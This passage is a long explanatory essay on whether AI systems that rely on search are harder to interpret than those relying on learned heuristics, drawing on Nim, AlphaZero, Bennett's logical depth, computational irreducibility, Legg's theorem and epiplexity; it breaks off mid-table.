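# Do search-heavy AI systems become less interpretable than pattern-learning ones?

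## Search, learned heuristics and what there is to interpret

Interpretability research tries to give people a correct and usable account of how an AI system works. Most of it deals with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. Researchers then have to find out what the weights do.

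Many capable systems also search. A chess engine tries out moves and the sequences of replies that could follow before it plays, and language models often write a long chain of thought before they answer. People disagree about whether a system becomes harder to understand as more of its ability comes from search and less from what is stored in its weights. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "search" and "understand" to mean different things.

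### Two ways to an answer

In the technical sense, search means generating candidate moves, steps or answers at the time of use, evaluating them and keeping the best. A learned heuristic is a pattern, stored in a network's weights during training, that produces a quick judgement without trying out alternatives. Beren Millidge makes much the same distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A "direct" optimiser works out a fresh solution to each problem. An "amortised" optimiser has learned, from a stock of problems and good solutions, a function that goes straight from problem to solution. The accounting term fits because building the stock takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use, and each use takes little more.

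With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one keeps getting better at modelling the solutions in its data. A purely search-based chess program needs only the rules and an enormous amount of computing, whereas a purely learned one, as Millidge notes, has to be trained on millions of games.

Hardly anyone builds a system that relies on search alone for a hard problem, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures for chess as 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two moves and 8,902 ways to play the first three. A search that has to follow every line to the end of the game will never finish. It needs a way to pick out the few moves worth examining and a way to judge a position without playing it out, and learned heuristics do both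 well. In AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, a policy network proposes moves and a value network estimates who is winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores mainly the branches that look best by those estimates. Developers can also use search to train heuristics. In a technique known as distillation of search, they train a network to predict the result of a search, so that they can get the result later without searching.

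### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

Nim is small enough to show the difference in full. Two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter overall wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters.

A search program can solve this by working back from the end. An empty table is a loss for the player whose turn it is, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. Any other position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. The heaps can hold 0 to 3, 0 to 4 and 0 to 5 counters, which gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions, and a program that stores each result never examines more than that. Eighteen of these positions are losses for the player to move. Taking 2 from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, is the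 only one of the twelve possible opening moves that leads to such a position.

If someone asks why that move is right, the program's owner can point to the opponent's ten possible replies and to the answer that beats each.

| Heaps after the opponent's reply | Winning answer | Heaps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | take 1 from the 5 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | take 3 from the 5 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | take 2 from the 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
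| 1, 1, 5 | take all 5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 5 | take 4 from the 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 4 | take the 1 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 4, 3 | take 2 from the 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 4, 2 | take 1 from the 4 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 4, 1 | take all 4 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 0 | take 3 from the 4 | 1, 1, 0 |

To show that every position in the last column is again a loss for the opponent, the owner needs more tables of the same kind, down to the empty table. The tables are all correct, but as an answer to "why?" they amount to "because every reply loses".

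A second program uses a rule. It writes the heaps in binary, as 011, 100 and 101, and counts the ones in each column. The fours column has two, the twos column has one, and the units column has two. Marking odd counts with 1 and even counts with 0 gives 010, or 2. Mathematicians call this result the nim-sum, and programmers call the operation xor (3 xor 4 xor 5 = 2). The rule is to leave a nim-sum of 0. Only the heap of 3 has a one in the odd column, and changing it from 011 to 001 makes every column even. So the program takes 2 from the heap of 3, which is the move the search found.

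Bouton (1901) proved the rule in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. If all the columns are even, any legal move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one digit and makes some column odd. If some column is odd, the player can choose a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column, turn that one into a zero and set the digits to its right so that every column becomes even. The new number is smaller than the old one, so this move is always legal. A player who leaves even columns once can therefore do so on every later turn, and the opponent never can. Since all columns are even when the table is empty, only the player following the rule can clear it. Bouton lists 1, 4, 5 among the 35 safe combinations of three non-empty heaps below 16.

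Bouton notes in his first footnote that a Mr. Paul E. More had described a variant of the game to him in 1899, along with a method of play that was really the same as Bouton's, but that More "could give no proof of his rule". More could play perfectly and state his method in a few words. A short rule like his is a large improvement on the table of replies, but someone can have one, as More did, without being able to say why it works.

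None of this matters much with 120 positions, because a patient person could check them all. With 20 heaps of seven counters there are 8^20 positions, more than a quintillion. The search program stays the same length, but its working is too long for anyone to read. A person can still apply the rule by writing down 20 three-digit binary numbers and counting the ones in each column.

Neither program has learned anything, and the nim-sum rule is not a learned heuristic. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim to see whether they would learn the rule. On very small boards the programs learned to win, with search compensating for the networks' mistakes. As the boards grew, the value network's judgments became no better than random guesses, and the policy network stopped giving the search useful guidance. Zhou and Riis put the limit at fewer than ten heaps,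 where they would have hoped for fifty or more. They explain that the rule depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even, and that a partly correct parity calculation is no better than a guess. A chess position with one corner of the board hidden still gives some evidence of who is ahead, whereas a Nim position with one heap hidden may give none.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a "champion", which wins from the standard starting position, from an "expert", which finds the right move in any position that can arise. In Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a program can memorise the correct opening move after a little training, but they expect it would still be unable to find the right move in most of the positions that follow. Someone who examined the inside of such a champion would not find the nim-sum there.

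### Algorithm, weights, trace and decision

Whether people can understand the system in the Nim case depends on what they are trying to understand about it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its actual data and hardware. Creel holds that these are not necessarily connected. Making one clear sometimes helps with another, but often does not.

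For interpreting systems that mix search with trained networks, it is useful to distinguish the algorithm, the weights, the trace and the decision. The algorithm is the general procedure, stated without reference to any particular case. The weights are the numbers that training produced, together with whatever patterns they hold. In a trained system, they play much of the role that written code plays in Creel's scheme. The trace is the record of intermediate steps in one run, such as a search tree. The decision is one particular output, and understanding it means knowing why the system gave that output and not another, in terms that carry over to similar cases. The decision is separate from the trace because a person can have a perfect record of a run and still not know the reason for its output, as is true of the owner of the Nim search program.

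| | Search program | Nim-sum program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Try every move; a position is lost if all moves from it hand the opponent a win | Make every binary column even | Whatever procedure the weights have come to carry out |
| Weights | None | None | A large set of numbers with no labels |
| Trace | Up to 120 positions marked won or lost | Three binary numbers and one sum | The network's internal activity for one position |
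| Reason for taking 2 from the 3 | Every reply loses | It evens the columns, and the opponent has to unbalance them | The move got the highest score |

The search program's algorithm is as easy to understand as the nim-sum program's, and perhaps easier, since a child could follow it. Its individual decisions are much harder to understand than the nim-sum program's. A claim that search is "more" or "less" interpretable is therefore close to meaningless unless the speaker specifies what is being interpreted, such as the algorithm or a single decision.

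A big search tree is hard to understand because it is long and nothing in it lets the reader skip parts, not because the computer runs too fast. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described computation as opaque when it runs too fast for people to follow. Creel answers that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet people can understand it perfectly well afterwards.

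### Does search take structure away?

*An Analogy for Interpretability* uses chess to argue that search removes the structure that explanations use. Zermelo's theorem covers finite games in which two players take turns and both see everything. The method behind it, which the Nim search program also used, labels positions from the end of the game backwards. A program that ran this method on an impossibly large computer would never lose at chess. It would fit in a paragraph and almost anybody could understand it, yet it would still beat everyone who did. The essay attributes the wins to the game tree, in effect a giant look-up table, rather than to the tiny program. To understand the wins, a person would have to fit the whole table in their head.

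A commenter on the essay replied that the table is huge but has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, however long that program runs. (This assumes a simple rule for choosing between equally good moves. If the table picks among them at random, the shortest program has to contain all the random choices.) The essay's author agreed and said this was the point, because low Kolmogorov complexity does not automatically make something interpretable. That seems right. The two Nim programs are also both short and determine the same eighteen lost positions, so length cannot explain the difference between them.

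They differ in whether a person can get from the general description to the particular case. According to the essay, people feel they have understood something when they know the rule and the example and can see how the two connect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar point more formally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They equate structure with compressibility, so data has structure when one can describe the process behind it in fewer bits than the data itself. They treat an explanation as a compression of the kind that helps people understand, which rules out a zip file because it compresses data without explaining it.

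The reasons people give for their decisions do tend to look like compressions. *Reasoning is not search*, another forum post, goes through a chess combination its author played online. He needed to move a rook, and all but three rook moves allowed White a queen check followed by a bishop move that closed the file he was attacking along. One of those three still let White give up the queen for a rook and a bishop, so he chose to sacrifice the rook on another square. He compared very few lines of play and spent nearly all his effort finding conditions that a move had to meet, each of which ruled out a whole class of moves. One player's recollection of one game proves little about human thinking in general, but it is a fair example of what people want when they ask for the reason behind a move.

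Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People understand a decision when they can bring it under a description that is far shorter than the list of cases it covers and that they can apply themselves.
2. A network that has to answer at once, with a fixed amount of computation, does well on new cases only if training has stored regularities of that kind in its weights.
3. Researchers can find those regularities and put them into terms that people follow.
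4. A system that searches when asked can reach the same answers with fewer stored regularities, because it can work out from the rules of the task what the other system had to learn.
5. The trace of the search does not make up the difference, because it lists cases without stating what they have in common.
6. So, of two equally capable systems, the one that relies more on search leaves people less to understand about its decisions.

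The conclusion is about decisions only. It is quite compatible with the searching system having the clearer algorithm.

Every premise is open to doubt, but premise 3, that researchers can find what the weights hold and translate it, has the least support from general argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which people cannot translate into anything they understand. They conjecture that few such concepts exist and call this a precondition for the whole field, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for it.

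Alex Flint's *Search versus design* is more pessimistic about trained networks. Flint uses "search" broadly, for any process that tries many candidate artefacts against an objective and keeps the best. This includes training, so learned heuristics are also products of search. On his account, human engineers alternate between construction and factorisation, which means rearranging what they have built into parts that each have a simple and accurate story. He calls an artefact comprehensible if it has such a story and consists of comprehensible parts with only a little glue between them. Training constructs but never factorises, and nothing in it favours the tiny fraction of programs for a given job that have tidy parts. His example is a network that learns to sort lists of integers and passes every test. He would still not stake lives on it, because there is always a longer list that nobody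 has tried. To trust it, he would want to take it apart and understand it piece by piece.

If Flint is right, moving ability out of the weights and into search at run time loses little interpretability, because the weights were never well organised. He does acknowledge evidence for the other side, quoting work by Chris Olah and colleagues on image networks. They found units that assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. People can recognise this structure even though nobody designed it. Flint replies that the decomposition took years of effort and still covered only fragments of fairly simple networks.

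The Nim experiments raise another problem for the conclusion, which compares two equally capable systems. On a large Nim board, there was no equally capable network to compare with. Chess raises a problem about explanation itself. Nim has a short rule that a search program bypasses, but nobody has found one for chess. If none exists, a program that wins at chess by searching has not replaced a simpler explanation.

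### Explicit goals and explicit steps

The opposite position is that search is the easier of the two to understand, because its steps and goal are explicit. A search tree records which alternatives the program considered and how it rated them. A person can look up another move in the tree or have the program examine it, which a network's score alone does not allow.

In Nim, the nim-sum rule explains a move much better than the search program does, but it shows the goal less clearly. In the search program, the goal is in one place, the label on the empty table. Changing only that label, from a loss to a win for the player to move, makes the program play the version in which whoever takes the last counter loses. The nim-sum program has no such label. Its rule, "Make every column even", does not mention taking the last counter, and a reader could study it for a long time without learning what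 it is for. To adapt the rule to the other version, Bouton had to extend the theory. The same combinations stay safe until only heaps of one are left, and then an odd number of heaps is safe instead of an even number.

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a way to make AI safe that relies on this property. The proposal assumes that a trained network contains a general search process that takes a target as input, and that the network has internal concepts matching things people care about. Researchers could then find the concept they want, such as the user's intention, and connect it to the place where the search gets its target, without having to understand the whole network. Wentworth grants that either assumption could fail and that the method does not look robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether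 trained networks contain such a search process. If they do, the search process would be more useful to interpret than the rest of the network.

A system with an explicit goal can still be unpredictable. Someone can know a chess engine's exact objective and how it searches, yet be unable to predict its next move. Millidge points out that a direct optimiser with enough computation can diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour, while an amortised optimiser should mostly stay close to what it did before.

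### Search that depends on heuristics

The remaining position is that search and heuristics never work alone, so asking which is easier to understand wrongly treats them as separate. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then the most important factor is how those plans were chosen. The search may have a clear target, but the process that generated the candidates has already determined most of the outcome.

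Wentworth replied that heuristics need not be so opaque or so specialised, because a system can produce them by relaxing the problem. If the walls of a maze are removed, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful guide through the real maze, whatever the start and finish. Another commenter countered with the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its search would carry over, but its estimates of whether a move helps to win would not, and its endgame tables, which store the solutions of positions with few pieces, would become useless. Shah eventually accepted that a network could have the architecture Wentworth describes, but still expected real systems to be tuned closely to the tasks they trained on, with search in a minor role. The two examples show only that general heuristics exist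 and that a strong system may not rely on them.

How much a system searches also depends on the quality of its heuristics. A reply under *Reasoning is not search* mentions alpha-beta pruning, the standard way to shrink a game tree, which drops a line of play once it clearly cannot change the choice of move. If the program looks at the best moves first, it skips almost everything else. Better move ordering therefore leaves a shorter trace from the same algorithm, and the knowledge that shortened it is in the heuristic.

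No single object from the list of four is therefore enough to interpret a mixed system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define their field, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of the network by itself, and they expect such accounts to fall short where a system runs the network inside a loop of further computation. The trace is not enough either. Zhou and Riis tried two chess positions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In one, White can force mate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network put 61% on a knight move and 16% on the queen sacrifice, but the search found the mate by the time it had examined fifteen positions. In the other, White can force mate in five, beginning with a quiet rook move. The policy network ranked a check higher, and the search examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, which an ordinary alpha-beta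 engine would have found almost instantly. A full trace of that failure would list the positions the program examined, but explaining why it kept missing the winning line would require studying the policy network's weights.

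## Logical depth and what long computations leave unexplained

Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish the two Nim programs because it doesn't measure how long they run. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that includes running time. It formalizes a common suspicion about search, that a long computation can reach a correct answer that nobody can explain without repeating the computation.

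### Length without time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program has to run on some fixed general-purpose computer, but the choice of computer makes little difference, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x.

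A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity more than ten bits below its length. The rest are incompressible, so their shortest program is in effect the instruction "print" followed by the string.

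*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a theory of explanation on this measure. It treats an explanation of a model as a second function that approximates the model, and counts that function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below a threshold representing what people can take in. Any explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on some inputs, because if the two agreed everywhere they would be the same function and have the same complexity. The paper also shows that an explanation that has to hold only over a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model, which helps anyone who wants to understand a single decision. But the threshold ignores running time, so the paragraph-long program for perfect chess falls well below it and counts as an interpretable and exact explanation of its own moves.

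### Bennett's definition

Bennett wanted a quantity that would be low for the zeros and the coin tosses, and high for objects that contain evidence of a long history. *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988) defines an object's depth as the time a standard computer needs to generate it from an algorithmically random input, meaning a program with no redundancy. Bennett based this condition on an analogy with science, in which a program that prints the object is like a hypothesis about how the object arose, and redundancy in the program is like an ad hoc assumption that a better hypothesis would derive.

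The exact version has two parameters. As Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, restates it, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Here d measures the depth and s the strength of the evidence for it. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, approach the same idea from the other side:

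depth of x at significance b = the smallest d such that some program p prints x within d steps and |p| ≤ K(p) + b

K(p) is the length of the shortest program that prints p, so the last condition requires p to be at most b bits longer than that program. Without this condition, every object would be shallow, because the program "print x" always runs quickly.

A million zeros are shallow, since a tiny program prints them in about the time it takes to write them down. A million coin tosses are shallow too. Their complexity is as high as it can be, so "print" followed by the tosses can't be made much shorter, and it runs just as fast. The digits of pi are deeper because the short program that produces them has to do a lot of arithmetic. Printing them from a list is quicker, but that program doesn't count because almost all of the list is redundant. Pi was one of Bennett's examples of a deep object,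 but it is only moderately deep. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) points out that a program can compute the digits in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits.

Bennett also mentions a puzzle closer to search. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch asked for a way to colour a 17-by-17 grid with four colours so that no rectangle has all four corners the same colour. There are about 10^174 ways to colour the grid. A short program could go through them in order and print the first one that works, but no computer could finish running it. A working colouring takes up only 578 bits, and a computer can check all 18,496 rectangles in it in an instant.

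It looks deep, but nobody has shown that it is, since some clever short program might find it quickly. This weakness affects the whole theory. A long enough calculation can prove that an object is deep, but no calculation can prove that an object is shallow. Bennett could not name any system that provably generates great depth relative to the memory it uses, because that would require settling whether every problem a computer can solve with modest memory also has a fast solution.

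### Why depth grows slowly

Bennett's main result is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability.

If p is a program with little slack that prints x in t steps, and q is a short rule that turns x into y in r steps, then running p and then q produces y in about t + r steps. The slack of this combined program cannot exceed the slack of p by much more than the length of q, because any way to compress the combined program further would also give a way to compress p. The combined program therefore has little slack, so y cannot be much deeper than t + r. If the process tosses coins, the record of the tosses becomes part of the program. Coin tosses are nearly always incompressible, so they nearly always add no slack.

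The proof needs q to be short, because a long rule can itself contain depth. Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrient, which under the law cannot quickly become a flask of bacteria, except by a very unlikely accident. If someone adds a single bacterium, the change is easy, because that cell already contained nearly all the depth of the final culture. A trained network is a very long q. When a chess network plays a strong move at once, without searching, any depth in its play came from its weights, which were computed during training. This is especially clear when the network was distilled from search, since its training examples are themselves the results of searches. The law therefore gives no reason to expect search to produce deeper answers than learned heuristics do.

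### The argument from depth

Applied to search, the argument would go roughly like this.

1. A long search can produce a deep answer.
2. No account of a deep answer is both nearly free of redundancy and quick to run.
3. People can follow an account only if it is short and quick.
4. So nobody can follow why a deep answer is right.

The first premise is true but easy to misuse, because a slow program can produce shallow output. The Nim search on 20 heaps would take impossibly long, but the nim-sum rule produces any of its labels in a few steps, so the complete table is shallow for its size. Nobody knows whether a complete table of best moves in chess is deep. Finding a chess equivalent of the nim-sum would show that it is shallow.

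A system can also be shallow even though its actual history was long. Bennett describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update in steps by one fixed rule. When it starts from a simple state, its depth rises steadily at first. After an extremely long time it is shallow again, because the evidence of its history has decayed. A fast program with almost no excess length could then produce the same state without going through that history.

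Another problem is that most questions about search concern single decisions, which contain too little information to be deep. Choosing one of 30 legal chess moves takes about five bits. Apart from a fixed overhead, a program that just names the move is at most about five bits longer than the shortest program that outputs it, so no move is deep at any useful significance level. A long proof or a whole table of moves can be deep, but depth doesn't explain why a program took a rook on a particular turn.

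The argument fails at the step from the second premise to the conclusion, and I think most readers would agree once they compare the two senses of "short".

The second premise is about accounts with almost no redundancy, while the third needs only accounts short enough for a person to read. An account can be highly redundant and still readable, as the 578-bit grid colouring and a mathematics textbook both are. The textbook's theorems all follow from a few axioms, so a program containing the axioms and an instruction to search for proofs could in principle replace the book, but students would find the book easier to understand.

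Allowing a slightly longer program can also greatly reduce the running time. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for some strings, allowing one more bit of program length cuts the running time by an amount that grows faster with the length of the string than any function a computer can calculate. For certain strings of n bits, the shortest program runs for longer than any computable function of n, while the "print" program takes a modest time. The two programs differ in length by only about n bits, so allowing one more bit must, at some point, save an enormous amount of time. These strings are extreme, and chess need not behave similarly. Still, failing to find a quick account at one length is weak evidence that a slightly longer one would be slow too.

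Bennett gives an example in which two objects hold the same information but the more compact one is useless. The longer object is a table that records, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops. The shorter is omega, a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will stop. Omega holds the table's answers in exponentially fewer bits, but extracting them takes so long that omega is shallow and looks just like coin tosses. The table is deep, and Bennett calls such objects "wise" because they make many other deep objects quick to compute. No program could write out either object in full, but the contrast also applies to explanation. People want an explanation that, like the table, already includes the results of the long computation, and they will accept a longer one to get it.

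Part of the argument still holds, because any quick account of a deep answer contains bits that look like coincidences. Someone who has the finished colouring can verify it, but can't say why those particular squares are red except that the colouring works. The owner of the Nim search program is in the same position, although a better account existed in that case.

### What an interpreter already has

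Jukic, in an undated post, applies logical depth to neural networks and draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that a network's weights are deep because training takes an enormous amount of computing and starts from data that are already deep. He concludes that there is "no way of cheating logical depth", and that interpreting a network fully would take at least as much computing as training it. He calls these "bold claims" and describes his use of depth as very loose.

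As evidence, he repeats figures from a status report on the field. A Google DeepMind team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3 required to build sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features, for its Gemma 2 models. Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. These demands are serious, but they come from particular methods and would be the same if the weights were shallow.

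One problem with the theoretical part of the claim is that, by the slow growth law, the time training takes sets only an approximate upper limit on the logical depth it adds. Training may add far less. Jukic partly concedes this when he says that training is probably not the minimal program for producing a network, though he adds that it is the best one available.

The second, more basic problem is that depth measures the work of producing an object from scratch, but an interpreter already has the weights. Bennett defines relative depth for this situation. An object y is deep relative to x if every near-minimal program for getting from x to y is slow. An answer may be deep in itself but shallow relative to the trace of the search that found it, because a program can read the answer off the end of the trace. A person can often use the trace to check the answer too, without repeating the dead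 ends.

An interpreter lacks a compact description of the weights, and the difficulty of finding one is separate from logical depth. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally hard to get from the object to a near-minimal program for it. A shallow object can be very cryptic. For example, a cryptographic pseudorandom generator can expand a short secret key into a million bits almost instantly. The output is shallow because the key and the generator make up a short, fast program for it, but recovering the key from the output alone may be infeasible. Interpreting trained weights could take far more computation than training did if they were like this output, or far less if they were like the table of Nim positions. We can't tell which they resemble more from the amount of computation used in training.

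### Computational irreducibility

A related argument concerns processes instead of objects. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its later state is to run it. The earth's orbit is reducible in this sense, because an astronomer can calculate where the earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea, has long held that irreducible processes are common even among very simple systems. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) looks for links between irreducibility and logical depth, and describes a really deep string as one produced by a long computation that left traces in it.

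In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park argues from irreducibility against studying the insides of networks in detail. Park argues that large networks are more like ecosystems and brains than planets, so the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it there, and knowing its circuits offers no shortcut. Coarse models can still give reliable predictions, but only about a few things. Park's example is Fisher's principle, which correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring but leaves almost everything else about the animals undetermined. As a warning, Park points to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up that failed to produce a causally accurate model.

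One commenter on the post accepted that nobody could predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but pointed out that people can predict that it will win. If researchers looked inside a chess network and found a tree search and a value function that rated winning positions highly, they could guess that it would play well before it had played a game. They would be using detailed knowledge of the network to make a coarse prediction, and safety researchers mostly want coarse predictions, such as whether a system is deceiving its users.

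Another commenter, who had worked in neuroscience, objected to the comparison with brains, noting that researchers can read every weight and activation in a network exactly, run the same experiment on identical copies, and change any part they like. Park replied in the post that easier access would speed the work up only moderately, because irreducibility would remain. A third reply was that the argument "proves much too much", since people predict one another quite well from goals and habits. Park agreed about people and narrowed the claim to the difficulty of reading intentions from internal data and trusting the result in unfamiliar conditions. That worry is reasonable, but it no longer depends on irreducibility.

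Explaining a system is also different from predicting it. Park quotes the ecologists Beckage and colleagues, who note that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even though this may not help them predict what comes next. The same could be true of search. Perhaps nobody could have identified the winning move without doing equivalent work, but once it is played, a strong player can say what it threatens.

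Wolfram has since applied the idea directly to machine learning. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* replaces neural networks with grids of cells that each follow one of two simple rules. Wolfram starts with an arbitrary arrangement, changes one cell's rule at a time, and keeps any change that does not make the result worse. In one experiment, the goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The procedure succeeds easily, but most of its solutions are complicated and seem to just happen to work. A person can construct a simple solution by using the second rule in a single, correctly placed cell, but the procedure usually does not find it.

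Wolfram concludes from such cases that training picks out complicated processes that happen to fit the goal, and that people should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained system. He sees a general trade-off in which a system that people can understand cannot use the full power of computation. This agrees with Flint's view that training builds systems but never tidies them up and, like that view, implies that moving ability from weights to search makes a system only slightly harder to understand. The evidence is rather thin, however, because Wolfram's grids are tiny and he judges that they lack a mechanism largely by looking at pictures of them. The Nim table would also look complicated to someone who did not know about binary columns.

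Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, had already found such pockets in cellular automata, his favourite systems. They grouped cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that would describe how the blocks behave, ignoring the details inside. They found such rules for examples from every class in Wolfram's classification, including at least one irreducible automaton that can carry out any computation. So a system can be irreducible at the level of cells and still be predictable at a higher level. As Wolfram stresses, the predictable features may not be the ones people care about, and researchers can find out only by looking.

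### Legg's theorem

The last of these arguments is that powerful predictors must be complex. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers programs that read the beginning of an infinite sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that any program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

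For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor is therefore wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since its program is just the predictor plus a few instructions. So for any simple predictor, there is a simple sequence that it fails to predict.

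In the comments on Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building powerful world-models that people can read, someone used the theorem to argue that if more capable means more complex, a model that is both powerful and easy to interpret looks unlikely. Ruthenis answered that high Kolmogorov complexity does not make something a monolithic mess. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but its structure lets readers go straight to the part they need. Ruthenis is right about the theorem, but the answer leaves open whether trained networks are anything like Wikipedia, which people wrote and organised for other people to read.

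Legg's constructions further weaken the pessimistic reading. To show that a complexity of about n is enough, he describes a predictor that runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts from those that match the sequence so far. Besides a few fixed instructions, it needs only one number of about n bits, which records how many of those programs never stop producing output. The "necessarily complex" predictor is therefore a brute-force search whose algorithm is easy to understand. Nearly all its complexity is in the number, which has no parts for a reader to study.

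Legg also proves that beyond some value of n, which he puts on the order of 1,000, no proof in a given formal system can show that any particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and output the first predictor proven to do so. That would be a contradiction, because such a predictor has to be complex, and the output of a short program is not. The result rules out proving that a predictor is this general, but it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding how the predictor works or why it made a given prediction.

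Another of his results limits the theorem's practical reach. One short, fixed predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose nth bit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps, which includes practically any sequence that anyone could generate. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one that fits. The theorem therefore rules out simple predictors only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

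With 100 bits of data, though, that short predictor already needs up to about 10^60 steps. Legg gives his predictors unlimited time, which lets search replace nearly everything a system might have learned. A predictor with a time limit has to avoid most of the search, so it needs stored knowledge of which possibilities are worth trying. A measure of that knowledge has to include the observer's time limit in its definition. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines such a measure, which has logical depth among its predecessors.

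## How much structure a limited observer can use

Legg's short predictor needs almost no stored knowledge because it has unlimited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds a time limit and defines epiplexity as the length of the best program that runs within it. Epiplexity can fall sharply when the time limit rises. This is probably the best formal support for the claim that search removes structure.

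### A time limit on the program

The definition covers programs that predict by assigning probabilities. Such a program, P, must be able to give the probability of any possible data X, and to generate samples of its own, within T steps. The higher the probability P gives the actual data, the fewer bits someone who has P needs to record them. A probability of 1/2 requires one bit, a probability of 1/4 requires two, and in general the number of bits is log 1/P(X), with logarithms to base 2.

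A complete description of the data then has two parts, the program and the bits that the program leaves unpredicted. Out of all the programs that meet the time limit, the definition picks the one with the smallest total:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over all the data the source might produce. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum. Time-bounded entropy is the second term for that program, the part of the data that still looks random to an observer with this much time.

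Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity. A program gains nothing by memorising one sequence of tosses, because its performance is averaged over every possible sequence. An endlessly repeated pattern also has almost none, because a tiny program captures it. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow in Bennett's sense. The paper proves that if the generator's secret key is picked at random and the observer doesn't know it, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. Epiplexity fits an interpreter's position better than logical depth does, because someone looking at a million bits of this output can learn almost nothing from them, however short the program that made them.

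X is normally a whole dataset, so epiplexity, like logical depth, applies to a large body of play and gives very little information about one move.

### Three programs for one game

Suppose an observer sees 200,000 positions drawn at random from a very large made-up game and has to predict, for each one, whether the player to move can win. Only three programs are available.

The guessing program is 100 bits long and gives every position a 50% chance, so it leaves 200,000 bits unpredicted. It runs almost instantly. The pattern program contains 50,000 bits of rules of thumb, leaves 5,000 bits unpredicted and needs a million steps. The simulator contains only the rules of the game, which take 1,000 bits, and plays every position out to the end. It leaves nothing unpredicted but needs a billion steps.

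| Time limit T | Best program | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million steps | Guessing | 100 | 200,000 | 200,100 |
| A million to a billion steps | Pattern | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
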